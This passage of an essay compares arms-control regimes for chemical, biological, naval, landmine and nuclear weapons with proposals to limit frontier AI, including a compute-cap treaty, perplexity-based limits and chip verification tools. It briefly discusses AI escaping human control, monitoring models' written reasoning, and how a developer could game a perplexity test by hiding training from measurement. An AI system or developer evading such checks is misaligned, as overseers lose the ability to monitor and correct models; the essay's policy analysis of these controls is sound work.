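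The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, and so did a change in what the great powers wanted. American commanders no longer thought they needed chemical weapons to respond to a chemical attack. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up even retaliatory use once a convention was in force. This change probably contributed at least as much to the agreement's success as the horror of Halabja did.

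The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It now has 193 members, who promise never to make, store or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so one country's violation no longer releases the others. It works roughly as follows:

1. A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, where it keeps them, and any plant that has made them.
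2. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague compare the declaration with what they find, and mark or seal the stores.
3. The government destroys the weapons at its own expense, while inspectors watch on site. It also has to destroy its production plants or convert them to peaceful work.
4. Inspectors go on visiting commercial chemical plants. The rules are strictest for substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, of which a country may keep at most one tonne in total for purposes like medical research and testing gas masks. For phosgene, a war gas that industry also consumes in bulk, a plant mainly has to declare what it makes and accept inspections.

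Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another country. No government did so in the first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass whoever asked for it.

Destruction took far longer than the negotiators had planned. Members were supposed to finish by April 2007, or by April 2012 with an extension. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, finished in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. By then the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

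A country can destroy all the weapons it has declared and still keep others hidden. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, attackers used a nerve agent of the Novichok family to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. A hidden supply too small to win a battle can still be enough for an assassination.

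### Syria after 2013

Syria built its chemical weapons largely to deter Israel, and it had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1968. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. The rebels had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. The attack is one of the stronger arguments against leaving stockpiles alone, because a government may acquire a weapon for a purpose that even its critics can understand and then use it against someone weaker.

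After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013 and declared its stockpile. Foreign ships carried the most dangerous chemicals out of the country, and by August 2014 the OPCW had reported that more than 1,000 tonnes had been destroyed.

The attacks continued, and from 2014 government helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine on towns. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but the Convention doesn't list it as a controlled chemical because it is also used to purify drinking water. In April 2017 sarin killed around 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The government had either hidden some of its old stock or made more. *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend, counts at least 336 chemical attacks in the war, about 90 per cent of them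 after Ghouta.

Removing 1,000 tonnes of the worst agents under the stockpile ban probably limited what the Syrian government could do. No later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta, and chlorine is a much poorer weapon than sarin. Fear of American strikes may also have restrained the government. Other punishment was weak. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation in late 2017, and OPCW members waited until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

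A frontier model has many lawful uses, so it is closer to chlorine than to sarin, but Ferret's list of unreported flaws is closer to sarin.

### Limits on the use of landmines

A rule on use is hard to apply to mines because the soldier who lays one doesn't choose whom it hurts, and a farmer may set it off twenty years later. To have any effect, the rule has to cover where and how soldiers lay mines, which makes it closer to a limit on deployment.

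The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement of 1980, took this approach, and governments tightened its section on mines in 1996. The revised section let armies keep as many mines as they wanted but restricted which ones they could use and how. Antipersonnel mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. If an army scattered them from aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten could still be active after 30 days and, with a back-up device, no more than one in a thousand after 120 days. Soldiers who planted longer-lasting mines had to fence, mark and guard the area.

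These limits were modest because every government in the talks had to agree to them, including the heaviest users, as the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains. They are also hard to enforce. Russia accepted them in 2005, and Ukraine's foreign ministry accuses it of using antipersonnel mines "extensively" since 2014. The limits allow some of that use, and it is hard to check during a battle whether soldiers have fenced off the mines.

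In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the UN talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and 122 countries did. Members of the Ottawa Treaty, also known as the Mine Ban Treaty, may not use, make, store or transfer these mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and the treaty allows no reservations. Mines that only a vehicle's weight sets off remain legal.

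According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Of the Mine Ban Treaty's 162 members, 157 report that they have none. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the treaty, but the destruction is still impressive. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Global Rift maintains that for years even the main holdouts largely avoided using landmines, which would suggest a taboo like the one on gas.

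### Why Russia's neighbours left

No country withdrew from the Ottawa Treaty in its first 26 years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five governments cited Russia, a neighbour with a large army that has never given up mines and has used them in Ukraine. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, argued that any war on Polish soil would involve mines, and that the only question was "whether they would be Russian mines or also our own". She also said Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million antipersonnel mines (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). That number is hard to confirm, and Ukraine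 was supposed to have destroyed its stock by 2010. Paweł Zalewski, Poland's deputy defence minister, said Poland would lay mines only when there was a realistic threat of Russian aggression (The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*), which means keeping a stockpile but limiting its use.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty while at war, because a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and a country in an armed conflict at that point remains a member until the conflict ends. So in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used new mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that some are 3D-printed and that drones drop others. The exit rule therefore favours countries that withdraw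 before they are attacked, and Ukraine's neighbours were presumably aware of this.

States under threat have reached different conclusions about mines. Lebanon joined the treaty in the middle of a conflict. An article on the UN information service ReliefWeb argues that the danger to civilians far outweighs the marginal military advantage of mines. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided otherwise and chose to leave the treaty, and no other member could stop them.

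Finland and Poland can't act on the decision quickly, however, because they have to rebuild their stockpiles from nothing. Finland had destroyed a million mines by August 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by April 2016.

| | Finland | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal took effect | 10 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| Mines wanted | 1 million | Almost 15 million |
| First production | Planned for 2028 | Possible from late 2026 |

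Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that Finland hopes to sign contracts for the mines by the end of 2027. Buying abroad would be difficult because many of its partners still belong to the treaty and can't make mines. The army doesn't expect the full order until the 2030s, according to Европейская правда's *Финляндия планирует сделку о покупке миллиона противопехотных мин* (2026). In Poland, the arms maker Niewiadów plans to be ready for series production in the last quarter of 2026 and eventually to make up to a million mines a year (Portal Obronny's *Niewiadów i WITI łączą siły*). At that rate it would need about fifteen years to fill Poland's order by itself, so other factories will have to help.

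After watching a demonstration of a vehicle that lays anti-tank mines, which Poland never gave up, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country will "soon" be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. That is a fair estimate of how fast an army can field a weapon it already has. Finland announced in April 2025 that it would leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and it will have taken about three years from then to get its first new one.

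A ban on stocks can fail, but it fails slowly and in public. Finland's neighbours and allies have years to object, offer help or make their own preparations. A government that keeps a weapon in its depots and has only promised not to use it can break that promise within hours. Much of the difference is the time it takes to set up production, though, and Ukraine's 3D-printed mines suggest that this delay shrinks as production gets easier.

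### Would a rule on AI use hold?

The ban on gas held best when the victim could hit back, when everyone would know at once who had broken the rule, and when the rule was simple. Most generals also didn't much want the weapon, which helped. Frontier AI meets these conditions in some cases but clearly not in others.

The United States and China could each answer a serious AI-assisted cyberattack with one of their own, which might deter an attack on a power grid. The threat of retaliation hasn't deterred spying, as the Chinese campaign that used Claude Code showed. Hospitals and small software firms can't retaliate, so they are in Ethiopia's position unless a government is willing to act for them. The threat also won't deter everyone who might misuse a model. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released home-made sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had no territory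 to defend and didn't share the taboo against chemical weapons.

Attacks using AI are harder to attribute than gas attacks were. In 1940, a gas attack on London could only have come from Germany. The culprit in the Hugging Face break-in was not publicly known for about a week, and an attacker trying to hide could remain unknown for much longer.

A complete ban on a use is also hard to write for a general-purpose model. A ban on using AI in cyberattacks, for example, would conflict with the work of the many security firms that attack their own customers' systems to test them. Narrower rules are more promising. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits use but leaves both countries free to build any model, and it is as easy to understand as a ban on poison gas. Although neither country can check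 whether the other is complying, they have little to gain from cheating.

The biggest difference is in demand. Generals could leave gas in a depot for years without missing it, but a developer would lose money every day under a limit on the ordinary use of its frontier model. But no developer profits from helping a customer design a pathogen, so companies may well obey a ban on that. The danger there comes mainly from customers who bypass the safeguards and thieves who steal the weights.

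The exception for careless rivals in OpenAI's safety framework resembles the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, but it is a weaker deterrent. A country that answered gas with gas would hurt its attacker, and the prospect of this kept both sides in check. A company that answers a careless release with one of its own does little harm to its rival. Both releases put the public at risk, and the public can't retaliate against either company.

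## Can accumulation be defined and verified?

A limit on accumulation needs a definition of what people may not hold and a way for others to check, but it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to retaliate. Defining and checking are easiest when the thing being limited is large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else, and battleships fitted that description better than almost any other weapon.

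### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning fleets they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
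|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five governments started few new ones for ten years. The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. They counted crew, weapons and ammunition but not fuel, so that a navy with long routes wouldn't be at a disadvantage for carrying more of it.

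Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped or cancelled most of the capital ships it was building, Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had just ordered, and Japan gave up its plan for a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI. It notes that the treaty listed by name the ships to be scrapped and that governments gave each other inventories of their fleets.

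The naval treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could often see, and nobody could pass one off as a merchant ship.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have, so the navies competed in cruisers instead, and many of the new ones were as large as the treaty allowed. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited heavy cruisers, defined as those with guns larger than 6.1 inches, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. France and Italy didn't join that part of the treaty. Japan then built four "light" cruisers of the *Mogami* class with 6.1-inch guns, on mountings that it could replace with 8-inch ones. It made the change in 1939 and 1940, when the limits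 no longer applied.

It was also easier to lie about the weight of ships than about their number. The *Mogami* class officially weighed 8,500 tons but was in fact a good deal heavier. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British dockyard reportedly found that it weighed well over 10,000 tons.

Japan had wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States. When it didn't get equality, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed about 64,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. During the war, American intelligence still believed the guns were 16-inch.

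The treaty limited the ships it counted for about fourteen years, which is a respectable record. But it did not limit the types of ship it left out, and it depended on every major navy continuing to accept its share.

### A ban defined by purpose

Counting doesn't work for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single vial in days and may need dangerous bacteria to develop a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, therefore doesn't list forbidden organisms or set a limit in grams. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

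Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a small culture of anthrax for testing a vaccine but not a tonne of anthrax for filling bombs, and it covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same criterion but adds inspectors and lists of chemicals. But a violation depends partly on what the owner means to do, and a fermentation tank looks much the same whether it is for vaccines or weapons.

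The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government was one of the treaty's three official keepers, but it expanded its weapons programme in the years after signing. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

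In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist they consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the military site, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its map in 1994, fifteen years after the leak. Western governments had learned the scale of Biopreparat only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected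 to Britain.

Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had closed its offensive programme, but the treaty gave it no way to prove this.

Inspections might not have settled the matter. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment they found very suspicious, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for each item. A later agreement on mutual visits broke down before anyone from abroad entered Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for all members, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets without catching a determined cheat.

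### Reassuring a rival without helping it

That American objection is an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why two rivals rarely agree to arm less, even though both usually end up poorer and about as secure as before when they arm. They think the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying but not so much that it endangers the country.

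In a simplified version, let m be the least a country must reveal for its rival to detect cheating in time, and s the most it can reveal without giving the rival a dangerous advantage. An agreement is possible only if m is no larger than s. For battleships, m was small, because a count of hulls revealed little that a naval attaché didn't already know. For germs, m may include laboratory notebooks and details of the country's vaccines, which would help an attacker choose a germ that the vaccines don't stop.

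Iraq had reason to worry about inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for forbidden weapons. American intelligence used the operation to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services, as newspapers revealed in 1999. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of the organisations that protected him. Iraq also obstructed the inspectors because it was hiding things from them, but even an innocent government might have hesitated to let them in. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* similarly warns that information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal a country's other capabilities or give its enemy targets.

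The theory explains rather well why governments so often prefer limits that a satellite can check, but it explains less about why they sometimes change their minds. Moscow refused on-site inspections for decades, then accepted them in a 1987 missile treaty. The weapons hadn't become any easier to inspect, but the leadership had changed. In a recent book summarised by New Books Network (2026), Vaynman addresses this, arguing that political upheaval at home can open the way to agreement between rivals.

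Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why dual-use technology blocks some agreements and not others. Governments have managed to control reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships, although all of these have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe think two features matter: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

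Inspectors have to look closely when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and looking closely exposes a lot else when the technology is widespread. Either problem is manageable alone. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations closely resembles one that enriches it for bombs, but a country has only a few such plants, and inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. When both problems occur together, any inspection close enough to tell the uses apart also exposes too much unrelated information.

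Frontier AI seems to be in that position. Ferret's file doesn't reveal its owner's purpose, and the computers that run it may also hold the records of banks, hospitals and spy agencies. But the thousands of specialised chips that train a large model are much easier to recognise than the model's purpose. People who want to limit accumulation have therefore mostly proposed measuring computing power.

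### A draft treaty on computing power

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems whose development took more than an agreed amount of computing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since drafted a much more detailed treaty. It aims to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the race to build superintelligence as a coordination problem, in which nobody gains from an AI that escapes human control but each competitor gains from pushing ahead.

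The draft would divide training runs by size.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it further trains an existing model | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approved methods, and after American and Chinese inspectors on site agree |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

These limits are very low. The ban would begin at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's heavier duties and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

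The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability that no inspector could safely test. Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan treated unauthorised uranium mines the same way. This is sensible because inspectors then have to establish only how much computing a training run used.

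To do that, they would need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to be in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore do a small run in secret, but a forbidden one would be slow. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to locate data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the task may become quite difficult below 100. The threshold of 16 is well below what anyone can confidently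 detect from outside, so the draft relies on sales records, police work and whistleblowers to find smaller clusters.

New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging industry of its own.

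Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors would have to check what they are used for. Training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data centre limited to slow cables could run models for customers but not train them. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Suppose China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada. It could request a challenge inspection, and if the coalition's council approved unanimously, the United States would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's only founding members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would at least learn something from the refusal, and both governments would continue to spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge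 inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off appears in several other clauses of the draft. Inspectors would see a company's training code and data, which are probably its most valuable secrets, but only under supervision and without taking copies. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks, which makes the draft easier for a government to accept. But a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would presumably do it in one of those centres.

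The draft would also ban research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence. This has most of the same difficulties as a ban defined by purpose, because work on a better medical model may also improve general ones. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to verify whether AI work is benign or dangerous. Scher and colleagues hope to interview and keep track of the people able to do such work, and estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. The Soviet weapons programme employed several times as many people and stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. But a secret AI project would also need chips, which would make it easier to find than a laboratory, at least while training still takes a lot of them.

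### A cap that loosens by itself

The draft restricts research because a fixed cap on compute gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a run could do what would take nine times as much compute with today's methods.

The table applies this to the ban at 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time 16 unmonitored H100s would need to match what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today.

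| Years from now | Work done by a run at the cap | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × today's | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 27 × | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 81 × | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 243 × | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

Within about four years and two months, someone could match the results of a training run that is forbidden today without crossing even the threshold for monitoring. Regulators could lower the caps each year, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own unmonitored. After three years at this rate, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one. Scher and colleagues think governments might be unable to monitor ordinary computers and would be wrong to try.

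Barnett's lowest estimate is three times a year. At his highest, 60 times a year, the same compute would do 3,600 times the work after two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

But all these figures assume that research continues at its old pace. A cap would last longer if the ban on research were even partly successful, or if new methods depended on large experiments that the cap prevented. The arithmetic is strong evidence that a compute cap isn't enough on its own, but it can't be used to estimate how long a cap would last in combination with other limits. Competition would move to whatever isn't counted, as it moved to cruisers under the Washington treaty, but research is harder for rivals to see than cruisers were.

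### Perplexity as a measure of the model

Regulators could measure the model instead of the computing that went into it, which would avoid the problem of methods improving over time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that would use a score called perplexity.

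Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For each of the N tokens in a test, take the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss, or log-perplexity. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to the correct tokens in a four-token test. L is then about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

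OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities for the company's models on its internal code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, since Pachocki doesn't name the base.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
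| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that they won't pass until they can better understand and monitor their models, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He also thinks AI could conceivably make a burst of major discoveries about training as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep pace.

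A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for more efficient training methods, which lower perplexity. Developers can also monitor perplexity during a training run and stop before it falls to the limit, which they can't do with a test for dangerous abilities that appear only in the finished model.

A week later OpenAI included the idea in a broader proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want to limit how far AI surpasses people, even if it does what its developers intend, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.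 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the gap between AI and people. A model can already predict text better than most people, but its score doesn't show whether it can run a company or deceive an auditor. The other tests that Altman and Brockman would use are therefore necessary.

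### Why companies' scores don't match

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, first because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's system splits a passage of 1,000 one-byte characters into 250 tokens, and company B's splits it into 200. Their models predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. A reports a log-perplexity of 200/250 = 0.80, and B reports 200/200 = 1.00. Although the models are equally good, B's looks much weaker, by almost as much as GPT-3.5 trails the model that scored 0.76.

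Dividing by the length of the text instead removes this problem. Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure when Microsoft published its own score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the test text.

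Other companies don't have that text, and OpenAI can't reasonably publish its internal code. A public test would soon end up in training data, and a model trained on it would predict it too well. The choice of text also affects the results, because code is more predictable than novels and a company that trains mostly on code will do better on code. An independent body could keep a varied collection of unpublished text and test every company's models on it. The companies would only have to provide their models' predictions, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be mild. The body would still need to know that it was testing each company's best model.

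Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what developers do after the first stage of training. OpenAI concedes that reasoning step by step doesn't improve the score, although it makes models far more capable. Mowshowitz finds little difference in OpenAI's scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Mowshowitz still thinks the figures are highly useful for tracking one company's models over time.

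Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, a smaller improvement in the score may mean a larger gain in ability, so the limits would have to be set closer and closer together, at points nobody could identify beforehand. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

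Developers have so far tried to get perplexity as low as they can, but a binding limit would give a developer close to it a reason to want a worse score without a worse model. The developer could leave some material that resembled the test out of the first stage of training and teach it later, when no one was measuring. A regulator would have to repeat the test throughout training, and would need compute records to see whether an unusual amount of training came later. Perplexity and compute are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

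### Tools that exist and tools that don't

Much of what inspectors would need to count chips already exists, though mostly in other industries. Scher and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place. Methods for checking what the chips compute are much less advanced.

| Tool | What it could establish | Status |
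|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are present or switched off | Routine at nuclear sites, not yet at data centres under any treaty |
| Sales and factory records | Where new chips go | Companies keep them, but no international register exists |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions, not proven against a hostile state |
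| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether the owner described the work honestly | Proposed as a treaty inspection |
| Encrypted links between chips | How many chips are working together | Proposed |
| Secure records of training | How much compute a run used, and how | Proposed |
| Licences built into chips | Whether the owner still has permission to use them | Proposed |

A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer with a reply that only that chip can produce. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the connection may just be bad. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to do this kind of check. Honest customers can use it to show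 that they haven't passed their chips on, but it won't expose smugglers because they won't install it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines the more ambitious tools. A chip with built-in licensing would stop working when its licence ran out, so a government could disable it without knowing where it was. Secure records could show an auditor how much computing a run used while keeping the model itself private, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off considerably. But both tools depend on chips that can resist tampering by a well-funded government that physically holds them. The paper treats tamper resistance as an open problem, along with protecting the owner's data and making one system work across many chip designs.

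Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that chips with mechanisms that can resist secret cheating by a state were probably two to five years away. They thought owners might be able to add the mechanisms to existing chips a year or two after that. Until then, their treaty would need inspectors in the buildings that house the chips, or the chips would have to stay switched off.

None of these tools would detect Ferret's list of 400 flaws. The list would fit on any laptop, and its owner could compile it on declared chips while inspectors watched, because searching code for flaws is a permitted use of an existing model. Only someone who had seen the list could report it, just as the West learned about Biopreparat from insiders.

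## How quickly could a held capability be fielded?

Inspectors are useful only if they can spot a violation while others still have time to respond. The time available depends largely on what the violator already holds. If fielding a capability takes years, a government can leave stockpiles alone and act when somebody starts to field them, but if it takes hours, a rule that applies only from release or use may leave nobody time to act.

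### Work remaining and the rate of work

Breakout time is the work that remains divided by the rate at which a party can do it. If a weapon takes W units of work in total, and a party has already done S of them and can do R more each month, then:

T = (W − S)/R

Suppose a weapon takes 12 units of work and a factory does 1 unit a month. A country that starts from nothing needs 12 months. A country that has already done 8 units needs 4 months with one factory, or 2 months with two. Inspectors who visit every three months would catch the 12-month and 4-month builds in progress, but the 2-month build could start and finish between visits.

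### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235. Most power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Iran raised the share with fast-spinning centrifuges and said its purposes were peaceful.

According to JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the 2015 agreement, Iran's breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium it has, how enriched that uranium is, and the number and efficiency of its centrifuges. The amount and enrichment level of the uranium determine how much of the work Iran has already done, and the centrifuges determine how fast it can do the rest.

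The Washington Institute, another think tank, estimated that producing enough uranium for one bomb from natural uranium would take about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Before the agreement Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each of which could do up to one unit a year, so it would have needed six to seven months starting from natural uranium. But it also had a stock enriched to 3.5 per cent, which cut the time to three months. The centrifuges could do only 2,250 units in three months, so the stock represented more than half of the 5,000 needed. It saved this much because most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes in the early stages, when there is far more material to process.

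Negotiators could have reached the same breakout time in several ways, such as letting Iran keep more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges (Defense One, *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, 2020). The American team had instructions to raise the time to one year and hold it there for at least a decade. It did this by limiting both Iran's uranium stock and its enrichment rate (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D* and *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*).

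| What the agreement limited | Limit | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges (rate) | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 2026 |
| Size of the enriched stock | 300 kg of uranium gas | 2031 |
| Enrichment level of the stock | 3.67 per cent | 2031 |

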